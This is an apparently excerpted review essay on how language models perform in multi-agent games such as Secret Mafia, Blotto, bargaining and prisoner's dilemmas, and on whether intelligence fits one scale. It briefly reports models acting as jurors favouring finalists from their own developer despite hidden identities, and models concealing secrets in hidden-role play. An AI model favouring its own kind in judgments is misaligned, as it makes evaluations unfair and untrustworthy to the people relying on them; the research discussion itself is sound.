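A model can fail against others because it lacks an ability it needs for any task. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its poker hands, mistaking cards of different suits for cards of the same suit or the reverse. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams, players of the hidden-role game Secret Mafia tried 45 times to protect someone who was already out of the game. Both are failures to keep track of the facts, which better general ability should fix and a good solo test would detect.

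Other failures look more social. The smallest models in *SocialGym* were not reliably better than chance at voting for hidden opponents. Keeping a secret also seemed to be a separate skill. In two of the games, how well models avoided revealing their side's secret correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, a test about what the characters in a conversation know, and at between 0.34 and 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

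Sometimes a model can predict another player's move but doesn't use that ability when choosing its own. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested three older models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and badly in games that require coordination. But GPT-4's behaviour changed when they asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. This couldn't have helped GPT-4 much if it had no idea what its partner would do.

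### When the missing ingredient is experience

If the gap comes from a lack of experience, practice with the right partners should close it without making the agent more capable in general. The best example is from the MINDGAMES competition, where one team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three games: Blotto, the word game Codenames and a three-player prisoner's dilemma. The model came first in the unrestricted division, ahead of GPT-5 guided only by prompts. Its lead over the runner-up was small, at 38.0 to 37.1, but GPT-5 was far stronger on nearly every general test.

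Another team found that adding a module for memory and deduction to a model lowered its win rate in Secret Mafia from 25% to 16.7%. The same design won 45% of its games after the team trained it on examples from a stronger model. A third entry, a network of only 6.8 million parameters that learned from language models, must have almost no general ability, but it won 78.4% of its Blotto games.

Practice doesn't always help. *SocialGym* had models play against themselves, reflect on the outcomes and write down strategies for later use, with mixed results. Practice can also be too specific. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a 2024 contest that tested agents with partners and situations they hadn't met. Several teams found that their agents did much worse in the final evaluation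 than during development.

Smith and colleagues extend Legg and Hutter's definition to cover a wide range of partners as well as environments. In some scenarios, copies of the agent formed the majority, and in others the agent was in the minority among unfamiliar agents. The situations included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and uniting two villages against raiders. The 25 teams averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that tried to act rationally.

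All the teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and could change only the code around it, so the contest can't show whether more capable models cooperate better. Agents built on this one model still differed a good deal as partners. The best ones stood out mainly in situations that called for persuasion.

### When the score measures something else

The Secret Mafia ranking can also mislead. In 50.3% of final-stage games, at least one player made an invalid move. Players could rise in the ranking by avoiding errors while others made them, so MINDGAMES warns that the results don't reflect strategy alone. The three-player prisoner's dilemma had no errors, so its ranking is easier to interpret.

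The scoring rule in *SocialGym* may explain part of the near-zero correlation for economic games. In two-player games, the player who earns more wins, regardless of the totals. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of bargaining offers that gave it less than half. If it would get 4 of 10 tokens by accepting and nothing by refusing, accepting is better for an agent that maximises its own reward, as Υ assumes, but *SocialGym* counts the 4–6 split as a loss. A model could therefore score badly because it plays to increase its own total and not to beat its opponent.

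In Agent Island, the jury's preferences affect the result. Models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer, although Murphy had hidden the players' identities. For OpenAI's models, the difference was 15.7 points. A model's score may therefore depend partly on whether the jurors reason or write as it does. Murphy accepts that this undermines the assumption that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing.

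Willingness to cooperate is harder to classify. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in auctions and other competitive games. In cooperation games, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. Differences in developer explained more of this variation than differences in model size, reasoning ability or generation.

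These habits affect a model's score, since constant defection against tit-for-tat earns less than half as many points as cooperation. GPT-5 Nano defected almost constantly, and Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating entirely in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round, which is a loss if points are its only goal. This may be because it failed to infer that defection could no longer be punished or because it favored fairness, and Affonso's experiment can't distinguish between the two.

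A high cooperation rate doesn't prove skill either, because the right amount of cooperation depends on the partner. Affonso argues that capability benchmarks can't reveal these tendencies, which seems plausible given the differences between developers. But the nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each, so this experiment doesn't show how they would play against one another.

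A cleaner experiment would take two models with equal scores on solo tests and vary one thing at a time. Practice with the same partners would show whether inexperience caused any gap in their performance against others, and rewarding each model for its own total would remove the incentive to beat the other. If the gap remained after both changes and with equal thinking time, a missing skill would be the most likely explanation. None of these studies did all of this.

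### Can all minds be placed on one line?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that the search for a single general ability is a mistake. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But there are many kinds of goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them. One formula could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula could give it a very different score.

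They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI systems combine abilities and failures in ways that people don't. In humans, an IQ score may go along with a wider set of abilities, but those abilities may not go together in a machine with a different structure and history. A model's exam results could then be a worse guide to how it negotiates than a person's would be.

The argument about weights is sound, but it doesn't show that all single-number scores are useless. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that reducing intelligence to one scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, and how weakly they are correlated is an empirical question. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.95, most reasonable formulas for combining them would give nearly the same ranking. The correlation of 0.62 between chess and Bargaining is high enough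 that general ability can't be dismissed, but performance in one game still can't replace a measurement of the other.

The strongest game player among current models isn't the best at everything, so its rank depends on how the tasks are weighted. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall ranking in *Schedule, Rank, Profile* by 63 points, but it came last of 39 in one of the board games, where it used more than twice as many tokens per turn as any other model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not conclude from this that it lacks general intelligence, since people have blind spots too, but a much weaker model would have been the better choice for that game.
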